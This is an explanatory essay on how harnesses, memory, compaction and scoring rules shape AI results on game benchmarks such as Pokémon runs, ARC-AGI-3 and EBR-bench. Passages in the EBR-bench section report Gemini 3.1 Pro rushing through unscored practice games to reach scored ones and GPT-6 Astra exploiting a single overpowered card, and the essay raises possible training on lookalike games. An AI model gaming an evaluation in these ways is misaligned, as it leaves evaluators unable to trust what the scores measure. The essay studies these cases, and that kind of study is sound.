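
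Help can also change the ranking. Among the ten models that played *Candy Crush* both with and without the modules, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth when it had them, and o3 rose from fourth to first. Most of the scores without the modules were close to random play, so that ranking was largely noise (and o3 played only once in each condition). This supports the benchmark's case for giving help, since a test can't rank models that all fail at the start. But o3 also wrote the lessons in the memory module for all the models, so a weaker model's score with memory depends partly on o3's ability.

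VideoGameBench, a 2025 test, took the opposite approach and gave models raw screenshots of games running in real time. The best model completed 0.48% of the games, and scores on *Pokémon Crystal* ranged from 0 to 0.9%, according to *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, a blogger's account of repeating a later run. In that later run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, from screenshots alone. The VideoGameBench scores are therefore out of date for the strongest models, but they may not be for other models. *ASH*, a 2026 conference paper on agents that learn from internet videos, reports that a general-purpose Qwen model made almost no progress in *Pokémon Emerald*.

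### The PokéAgent Challenge

The PokéAgent Challenge tries to separate the model's effect on performance from the harness's. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues describe each system by what it sees, its tools, its memory, how it gets feedback on its actions, and any extra training. They ran five leading models in the same harness on the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*, which they divided into 15 milestones ending at the first gym. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished every time, but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes.

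The game runs in real time, so quick replies count as well as good play. Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro on time but needed more actions. Similarly, in the competition on the same route, the team that used the fewest steps (649) came fifth on time, while the winner took 1,608 steps and finished in 40 minutes.

The organisers also put models into the harnesses that programmers use, including Claude Code and Codex, and gave them tools for reading the game state, pressing buttons and finding routes. These agents lost track of how far they had got. The challenge's own harness had longer-lasting memory and separate helpers that checked whether a goal was complete, which probably explains much of the difference. More information didn't always help. When the organisers let agents look things up in Pokémon wikis, some applied advice meant for a different version of the game.

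Karten, Grigsby and colleagues report that leading models achieved "effectively 0%" with no harness. Two months later, Karten, Zhang and colleagues reported that a Gemini 3 Pro model in a "minimal" harness had reached 98% of the milestones on a longer stretch of the same game, up to the third gym. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the minimal harness still helped the model. It provided a text map of the model's surroundings, taken from the game's memory, so the model didn't have to rely on screenshots alone. The game also moved on by a fixed amount after each decision instead of running in real time.

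In the same experiments, each model could improve its harness as it played by rewriting its prompt, notes and tools. This cut the Pro model's median cost from $215 to $130, and the model reached every milestone. The benefit was uncertain for the cheaper Flash model, whose best version reached 80% of milestones for $42, compared with 77% for $30 in the minimal harness. Flash-Lite, the weakest of the three, reached 20% of milestones in the minimal harness but only 3% to 13% when it had to manage its own tools. A harness can therefore exaggerate the gap between two models if only one of them can use it properly.

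Comparing models in a fixed harness can still reveal a lot about them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro played *Crystal* in the same harness, the newer model reached comparable early milestones in about half the turns. They differed most in a lighthouse with holes in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro ran out of safer ideas, stepped into a hole and found the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro went in circles and had used 16,403 turns by the time it won the next badge.

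Harnesses matter outside games too. *Self-Harness* (2026) tested three models on three sets of programming and app-based tasks. Each model proposed changes to its own harness, while the model itself and the benchmark stayed fixed. Scores rose in all nine combinations, though the method was likely to find some gains because it rejects changes that lower performance.

### A common harness or each model's best

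People who favour a minimal common harness want to know what the model itself can do. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* argues that with too much scaffolding, "we're hardly even testing the models, just the harnesses". Hershey deliberately kept Claude's harness simple, and said it would be trivial to build a better program for beating the game with Claude in the loop. The simple harness made Opus 4.5's progress easier to interpret. Earlier versions had been stuck at the same two places for months and the harness had changed only a little, so viewers could credit most of the progress to the model.

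The opposing view is that nobody uses a bare model for long tasks. imec, a Belgian research institute, describes the harness as the thing people install and run. Zhang thought Claude's framework had many shortcomings, and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. The score of the whole system is the useful one for someone choosing a product. Strands Agents, which supplies the harness, reports such a score in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, but readers can learn little from it about how the model would compare with another in the same harness.

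A common harness isn't automatically fair, though. If someone developed it while watching one model, it may favour that model. *Research Notes* describes having to give each model the same information in a different form. Claude read it well in the results of its tool calls, Gemini needed the text joined together ahead of the picture, and o3 often ignored it until it came as a separate message. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that when the model changes, whoever is improving the harness has to decide which parts to reuse and which to revise, and that the harness alone may not explain the earlier changes.

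If each model gets its best harness, nobody can show that the models received equal effort. The people behind the three Pokémon streams each had free use of only one company's models, so each spent months fixing those models' weaknesses. Adding a helper after a model gets stuck on a particular puzzle is also close to giving it a hint.

The common harness seems the better default for comparing models, as long as each model gets the same information and permitted actions, in whatever format it reads best. The best harness suits claims about what a product can do. Running two models in both a thin harness and a thick one is worthwhile if the budget allows. A model that leads in both is probably better at the task. If the order changes, as it did in *Candy Crush*, any claim about which model is better has to specify the harness.

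Letting the model build its own tools is a reasonable compromise, since the tools are then its own work. The tester still has to start every model from the same point and count the resources each one uses to build its tools.

### What a report must disclose

Epoch AI sets a good example by disclosing how it runs EBR-bench, its test based on a board game. It states that a model's main score is the better of two scored playthroughs, and that compaction is set at 250k, except for Anthropic's Fable models, which run at 90% of their advertised limit.

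A report on any interactive test should give:

- the exact model version, its reasoning setting and the dates of the run;
- the version of the game, any modifications, and where play started and stopped;
- everything the model saw each turn, including text from the game's memory and anything off screen;
- the full prompt, with any advice about the game;
- each tool and its limits, such as whether route-finding works beyond the visible screen, and whether the model could write code or search the web;
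- how much history the model kept, when compaction happened, and who could write or delete notes;
- any second model that gave advice, described the screen or wrote the notes, and whether it was the same model;
- every change to the harness and every human intervention during the run, with the time it happened;
- what counts as a step, how many buttons one step may contain, and whether calls to helpers count;
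- whether the game waited for the model, along with the hours, tokens and cost;
- the number of attempts, including those that the tester abandoned or restarted, and how the tester chose the one to report;
- a comparison in the same harness, preferably with the previous model and with random play.

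## Testing whether a model can work out unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can discover a game's rules and goal by trying things, which it has to do before it can plan. It is also the clearest case of how much a harness can affect a score. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Six months earlier, every leading model had scored below 1%.

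### The games

The benchmark has 135 games, each with several levels. The games are played on a coloured grid that changes only when the player acts. The first level of each game works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The foundation set up its own game studio to make them. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists what a player may need to know beforehand: that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, that one shape can be inside another, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers left out numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted each game to be new, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Random play was supposed to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although tutorial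 levels can be easier. In the game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, which requires sending the games to the model owners' servers, and keeps the other 55 for its contest. Scores on the public games are weak evidence that a model can work out unknown rules, since anyone can study those games in advance. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

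Comparing public and hidden scores also requires care because published descriptions conflict on which games are harder. The technical report describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the technical report's earlier description.

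### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize tested members of the public in person in San Francisco, in 90-minute sessions. Participants had one attempt at each game and no instructions. Staff prompted them to finish a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people solved every level. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

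ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that each game was solvable by at least some people, which the rule for selecting games guaranteed. A typical person does much worse. The counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only two of the twelve who tried sp80 did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the benchmark's own scale.

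momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% and less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation picked a measure that would produce it. That seems too harsh, because people did solve these games and the models of the time mostly didn't. But the slogan compares the best of a small panel with a single run of a model.

### How the score works

The scoring rule is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the number of actions the model took. The technical report defines the level score as

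S = min(1.15, h / a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed that level, so it excludes people who got stuck.

Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. A model that takes 30 gets (20/30)², or 44%. With 40 actions it gets 25%, and with 100 it gets 4%. ARC Prize stops the model at five times the baseline to save money, so 4% is the lowest score for a completed level. If the model takes only 10 actions, the ratio is 2, which the rule cuts to 1.15. Squaring that gives 132%. (The report's text puts the maximum at 115%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

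Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with *n* levels, of which the model completes the first *k*, the game score is

E = min((1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n))

with a score of zero for every level the model doesn't complete. The benchmark score is the average of E over all games. In a five-level game, a model that completes three levels can't get more than 6/15, or 40%, however quickly it plays them.

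The squaring and the weights make low scores hard to interpret. A model that solved only the first level of every six-level game, using three times as many actions as a person, would score 1/21 × 1/9, or about 0.5%, about the same as a model that worked out none of the rules.

ARC Prize changed the scoring rule soon after launch. The original baseline was the second-best player, which gave luck too much influence because an unlucky early choice in at least one level could put the shortest solution out of reach. In April, the foundation switched to the median player and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%.

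### From below 1% to 62.7%

The scores in the table are ARC Prize's official results on the semi-private games. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, and the table gives the score from the simpler one.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 0.50% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | GPT-5.4 (high) | 0.20% |
| March | Grok-4.20 | 0.10% |
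| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (high) | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (max) | 62.7% |

The ranking of models that score below 1% means little. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini was first at launch with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 was third with 0.25%. By the April report, Opus was first. The new rule can't be the only reason for the change, since GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20% even though the baseline was more lenient.

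ARC Prize published the spring scores with an analysis of how the two models failed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) noted that Opus 4.8 interpreted the games as objects and systems, where its predecessor had interpreted them as pictures, but still committed to a wrong sub-goal. Opus 5 later completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), though ARC Prize had time to test it at only one reasoning setting.

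### Two harnesses, step by step

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, scored only 7.8%. Its staff read the logs and found that the harness was making the model forget. Each turn went roughly like this:

1. The harness sent the model the current grid as text, along with the recent history of grids, moves and the model's own replies.
2. The model reasoned privately, then wrote a reply with an action and perhaps a short note.
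3. The harness carried out the action, kept the reply and discarded the private reasoning.
4. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

Suppose the model works out that a block turns only when it touches a wall. If it replies only "move left", it loses the discovery by the next turn and has to make it again. The model is told in its system prompt that its entire reply carries over, but not that its reasoning doesn't. The history was also limited to 175,000 characters, which hold at most about 40 grids of 4,096 cells each, while people need about 50 actions for one level of the game vc33.

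OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises old history, which the official harness drops. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and devised the benchmark, accepted the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but rules out harnesses made for the benchmark. Chollet granted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. Unequal settings may already have affected the July scores, since one dispute was over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's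 model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface offered.

For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize reported both conditions. Its "Standard" harness is the same minimal interface for every company's models, and the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" harness adds the company's own context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning (in a form that ARC Prize can't read) and compaction. Neither includes code execution or web search. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

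| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Provider Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |

Reasoning effort affects scores a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize publishes only one run per setting, so the differences of a point or two among the Provider Adapter scores could easily be due to chance.

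Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. One possible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, whereas the harness discards the private reasoning produced on the low setting.

### What the gap shows

The same model played the same hidden games in both harnesses, and neither harness gave it hints about them. The gap therefore measures how much Astra loses when it has to rely on its own notes. That is 36 points at max effort and 80 points at low effort. (The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, takes the best setting for each harness.)

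The gap doesn't show which setting helped more, because ARC Prize switched on both together. It also doesn't show how Astra compares with Claude or Gemini, because a fair comparison with the 99.9% would require running those models with their own companies' context management. ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare models, and believes that a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to solve the games with that harness. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

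For the narrower question of whether Astra can work out unknown rules, the Provider Adapter score seems to be the better evidence. The human testers had no notepad, but they remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. A harness that erases the model's reasoning after each action leaves it without that memory.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in the Provider Adapter harness by December.

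### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after models could finish the games. Instead, it found that a leading model tends either to miss how a game works or, once it understands, to play about as efficiently as people do.

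If that pattern holds, counting actions adds less to a simple count of completed levels than the designers hoped, though it still guards against brute force. A small neural network won a 2025 preview contest by predicting which actions would change the picture and trying those. It scored 12.58%, higher than every large model in the table until Opus 5, but on an earlier and smaller set of games.

Action efficiency does not count reasoning between moves, so it suits tasks where each attempt is expensive or risky, such as working on a live computer system, but is a poor guide to how long a job takes or what it costs.

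Astra's notes give some idea of how it used so few actions. It devised a compact shorthand for each game. In wa30, one short line recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. In s5i5, the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" listed changes to two mechanisms, which Astra named after their colour numbers. Such compact notes are especially useful in the Standard harness, where they are the model's only record of its reasoning. Opus 5 had done this before Astra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July that the model had translated games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections.

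In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, and Astra wrote programs for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a maze solver, then added one program for combat and another for moving patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as those of the model and its tools together.

People were much cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid each tester $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one solved. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, 27 times the base payment for a human attempt. But people fail more often. At their 42% success rate on the public games, each human solution costs around $35, which narrows the gap to about tenfold. ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with that of the electricity a brain would use, about 0.067 cents per game,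 but this sets a person's energy use against the retail price of a commercial service.

The expense limits who can check such results. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, and all twelve Astra runs cost more.

### Did the early scores prove that an ability was missing?

ARC Prize presented the March scores as a gap between AI that can follow instructions and AI that can explore, learn and adapt. Chollet rejected the objection that the scores were due to a bare prompt and the lack of a special harness, since ordinary people need neither a detailed prompt nor a harness. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* still treated a score of 7.8% as a sign that AI struggles with "fluid" intelligence, the kind needed for new problems. It put the human score above 90%, whereas OpenAI's estimate for the average tester was 48%.

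The harness clearly understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, but the model's 38.3% with retained reasoning was still below the average tester's estimated score. Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade* reports that the same model scored 96% in August with the company's own agent software, but that was on the public games, which developers can study when building such an agent.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% in March and Astra scored 62.7% in September, and neither could keep its private reasoning, so most of that increase must come from the models rather than the harness. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the March models with retained reasoning. Tripling their scores, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, would leave them at 1.5% or less, but there is no reason to expect every model's score to rise by the same multiple.

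Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code to search its own history. In a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded from these results that the ordinary interface wasn't holding models back, and that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games.

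The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it looks. The Duke researchers had built their harness around three other games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, so the 97.1% on TR87 appears to be a success on a game they hadn't seen. BP35 is also one of the hardest public games for people, who solved it in 2 of 14 attempts, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87. The experiment shows that Opus 4.6 could play at least one such game very well once it had a good way to consult its past, which makes it unlikely that the model lacks the ability completely.

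Another possibility is that newer models were trained on similar games. The hidden set prevents a model from memorising solutions, but a company could generate thousands of lookalike games and train on those. The technical report suggests that something like this happened, by accident or design, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model used the correct colour for each number in the puzzles, although the prompt never mentioned the colours. There is no comparable evidence that Astra was trained on similar games.

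Systems built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 can score highly on it. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. An earlier entry won a mid-contest prize that closed at the end of June. It used a small open model with 27 billion parameters, according to ARC Prize, and wrote Python code to play. Because contest entrants build for this one benchmark, their scores aren't evidence of general ability by the ARC Prize Foundation's own standard.

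The March scores were good evidence that those models couldn't reliably learn the games in that harness, but they gave little reason to think language models had a lasting limit. A score of 0.5% couldn't show whether the models were close to success, and their successors learned to play the games within six months.

ARC Prize wrote at launch that saturating the benchmark, meaning scoring so high that it no longer separates models, would not be "proof of achieving AGI". After Astra's result, it repeated that it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. Its reason is that the games have a narrow format, fixed mechanics and definite goals, and so lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. This is consistent with how it treated the low scores, since an AGI should pass the test, but so might a model that isn't one. However, the harness must give a model a fair chance for its failure to show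 that it isn't AGI, and it is doubtful that this was true for OpenAI's models before September.

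## Testing whether a model improves with practice

A model that works out the rules of a puzzle game, as in ARC-AGI-3, is learning within a single attempt. A model that learns on the job should also do the tenth job better than the first. Testing this requires a way for the model to carry lessons from one attempt to the next. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, built on the card game *Earthborne Rangers*, is the best-documented test of this kind. Its results changed a great deal within months of its launch in July 2026.

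### Separating learning from a good start

In one hobby project, a neural network started with almost no knowledge of the card game *Slay the Spire*, played about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer, and adjusted itself according to the outcomes. 8e9f's *Amber Eye* reports that it then won 90 of 100 games at the hardest setting with one character. A language model can't learn this way in an ordinary test because its network stays as the developer released it. Anything it learns has to be in text that it will read again later, such as its recent history, a summary or its own notes, so a practice test partly measures how well it takes notes.

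The score after practice also has to be compared with a control run, in which the same model gets no time to learn. In the version that Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes, a full run has ten playthroughs, of which only the last two count. The control run has two playthroughs, both of which count, and the model knows that it has to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is then

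learning score = best of the last two playthroughs after practice − best of two playthroughs without practice

Suppose model A completes 12 and 14 objectives in its scored playthroughs after practice, and 11 and 13 in the control run. Its learning score is 14 − 13 = 1. Model B completes 7 and 9 after practice, and 3 and 4 without it, so its learning score is 9 − 4 = 5. Model B learned more from practice, even though model A is the better player.

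Both halves of the formula need to take the better of two games, because the better of two games tends to beat a model's average through luck alone. If a model's results vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 3 objectives, the difference is about 1.7 objectives on average. Comparing the better of the last two games with only the first game would therefore make a model that had learned nothing appear to improve.

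Luck is still a problem with few runs. If the best-of-two scores also vary with a standard deviation of 3 objectives, five full runs and five control runs give the learning score a standard error of √(9/5 + 9/5), or about 1.9. A gain of 2 objectives would then be hard to tell from chance, while a gain of 5 probably wouldn't be. (Epoch cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five in September, to pay for a wider range of them.)

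The control can also include some learning, because a model can use in its second game what it learned in its first, so the learning score is a slight underestimate. Continual Learning Bench uses a different control: it compares a system that keeps its memory between problems with one that doesn't. In a talk published by Snorkel AI (2026), one of the people behind the benchmark explained that each series of problems has a hidden structure that only a system with memory can discover.

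### An obscure card game

Epoch wanted a game that models start out playing badly, with nothing obvious to stop them improving. *Earthborne Rangers* is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision isn't much of a handicap. The player builds a deck, then explores a wilderness. EBR-bench covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through this segment once, and mastering the game can take dozens of hours.

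Each playthrough has 21 possible objectives, which the model has to discover. They are missions to complete, rewards to unlock and certain notable events. The model gets the rulebook, a tool for looking up cards, a map, a text-based route-finder in case it reads the map badly, and a folder for notes.

For its July 2026 launch report, Epoch AI had models play the game 10 or 30 times in a row and found almost no sign of learning. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives an experienced player completed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only because they started higher. This is limited evidence for a general claim, because each model had only one to three runs and the human score came from one expert's memory of a recent game.

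The details of play make the finding more convincing. An in-game day ends when the player's deck runs out, and damage, which the game calls fatigue, removes cards from the deck. Careless players therefore get fewer turns:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

These figures fit a simple formula. A deck of 24 cards that loses one card a round to the ordinary draw and *f* cards to fatigue lasts 24 / (1 + *f*) rounds. The models pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles around them, so they had about half as many turns as the expert, and this didn't improve with practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fatigue did fall sharply in playthroughs 21 to 24, but because it was ending its remaining practice games as fast as possible to get to the scored ones, not because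 it had learned.

The models also experimented very little. A player chooses among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which gives 32 basic deck types, and the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. A sensible player would try many of these types, since four fifths of its playthroughs are free for exploration. Opus 4.8, though newer than GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1, tried only a fraction as many as either.

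A model may fail to improve because it writes poor notes or because it can't act on good ones. To find out which, Epoch gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor notes can't fully explain the failure to improve. Epoch later wrote a stronger guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, and the gain was larger. General advice such as "avoid fatigue" may be much harder for a model to use than step-by-step instructions.

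### Thirteen people and ten playthroughs

Between July 15 and August 15, 2026, Epoch had people play under conditions close to the models'. It recruited 15 participants, some of whom already knew the game, from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives and 50% for reaching 15. They read the game as text, in a slightly more comfortable layout than the models', and could stop practising early if they declared beforehand which two playthroughs would count. Epoch excluded two people who dropped out, which may have inflated the human average if they left because they were struggling.

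The best human score so far is 21 out of 21. Epoch AI reports that since GPT-6 Astra's release in September, frontier models have on average scored above the median person and have occasionally matched the top person.

Comparing how much people and models learn is harder. A person can't forget eight games and start again, so the human learning score subtracts the best of that person's first two playthroughs. People knew those games wouldn't count and might not have tried to score, which would exaggerate their learning. Epoch read the transcripts and found nobody treating the early games as throwaways. Prior experience lowers the human learning score, because someone who already knows the game has less left to learn.

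### When to summarise the history

Ten playthroughs are far too long for a model to keep in view, so the harness relies on compaction. Epoch first set it to summarise the history at 250,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). In late July it raised the limit to about 90% of each model's maximum, which is usually 880,000 tokens for GPT models and 950,000 for others. Giving a model more of its past seems bound to help, but for most models it didn't:

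| Model | Effect of the lower limit on the score (percentage points) | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

The smaller differences may be noise, but the two large ones show that this setting can determine which model ranks higher. Switching from one limit to the other shifts GPT-5.5 by more than five objectives relative to Fable 5. A possible explanation is that a very long record of old games distracts most models, while a summary gives them the main points.

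For a while Epoch ran every model at both limits and published the better result. This is a reasonable way to find what a model can do, but it favours models with erratic scores, because one of their two results is more likely to be unusually high. Since September, Epoch has used the higher limit only for the Fable series, which clearly benefits from it. The leaderboard still shows the better of the two results for older models.

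### The overpowered card

GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists the researcher's work. It did this by exploiting one card that lets the player skip much of the fatigue management and careful travel the benchmark was meant to test. The best human participant had also exploited the card, but earlier models had used it without taking full advantage of it.

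On September 22, Epoch banned the card, removing it from the game and from all the reference material. It retested GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without the card and replaced their scores. Astra's published score also comes from a run without the card. Scores for older models predate the ban, but Epoch expects the ban would not change them, because several strong models other than Astra did about as well without the card.

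There is a good argument that this repaired the test. A model that always scores 21 can't show any further improvement, and two models that both score 21 may differ greatly in how well they play the rest of the game. Epoch wants to measure learning across the whole game, and it considers the card "one weird trick". Once a trick like this is widely known, later models may learn it in training, and their scores would then be weak evidence of what they had learned from playing.

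The counterargument is that the benchmark was meant to show whether a model can discover how to do well at an unfamiliar task, and Astra apparently did that. The card was legal, and an employee who found a shortcut that made half the work unnecessary would get credit for learning the job. Epoch also changed the rules after seeing the results, and the change lowered only one model's score. The human participants played before the ban, so Epoch's charts show human scores from games with the card alongside newer models' scores from games without it.

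If Astra exploited the card just as well in a control run of two playthroughs, its perfect scores are evidence of skill on the first attempt. If it needed several practice games to see what the card could do, the scores are some of the benchmark's best evidence of learning so far, and a ban would hide it. The ban seems justified for comparing future models, as long as readers treat EBR-bench with and without the card as separate tests and Astra's original result stays on record. Epoch's plan partly meets these conditions. It will run new models under both rules, but its charts will show only the scores with the ban, and it will write about the others if they are notable.

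### The latest results and the outside audit

In July, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice "in one experimental setting", and other frontier models had gained 2 or 3. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This is hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's earlier gain, unless that gain came from a non-default setting. Epoch has one such setting, in which a head agent can send up to four copies to play at the same time, in the hope that they will try more varied strategies. The July finding that models don't improve at this game no longer holds for the best of them.

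People already disagreed about how far these gains measure an ability to learn. Epoch had paid Generality Labs, a firm that audits benchmarks, to review the original version of EBR-bench in July. The auditors admired it as a game but thought that as a test of learning it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning it failed to bring out what the models could do. They also found a bug in the game engine, which Epoch fixed in August.

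The auditors pointed out that a model could learn only through its notes and the summaries of its history, and suggested running it without one or both. Epoch agreed about how a model could learn but did not fully adopt the suggestion, because models fill their available history several times in each playthrough and could hardly finish a game without notes or summaries. It offers the two-playthrough control as an approximation. The auditors also asked for substantially more playthroughs, but Epoch declined. It had begun trying runs of 18 on July 27, four days before the review, and dropped them in September because they cost a lot and changed little.

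Epoch declined the other suggestions too. The auditors had seen models fill their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and leave contradictions in them, so they wanted the harness to make models reorganise their notes regularly. They also wanted it to warn a model before each summary and schedule the summaries between games. Epoch answered that keeping notes in order and coping with interruptions are part of the ability it wants to measure. That is fair for a claim about how a model behaves when nobody manages it, but you can't conclude from a low learning score that the model is unable to learn.

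The last disagreement is about how models summarise. Epoch lets each model use its own company's method, because customers would use it too. The auditors wanted all models to use the same method. Epoch found this suggestion compelling but declined it, so when one company's model learns more than another's, the summaries may be part of the reason.

### *Slay the Spire* and its sequel

In *Slay the Spire*, the player climbs a tower, fights turn-based battles with a deck of cards, and chooses new cards along the way. Death ends the run. Epoch's benchmark SpireClimb has models play it by clicking on the screen, for long stretches and without help. Ou and Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, report that frontier models could barely beat the game a few months earlier. Epoch AI gives these win rates, with estimates for top human players:

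| Game and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Top humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slay the Spire*, easiest | 98% | – | – |
| *Slay the Spire*, hardest | 17% | 20% | 85% |
| *Slay the Spire 2*, hardest | 35% | – | 95% |

The "rapid improvement" here is from one model release to the next, which is different from a single model improving as it plays. A developer could train each new model to win more often than the last, even if none of them learned anything from losing a game.

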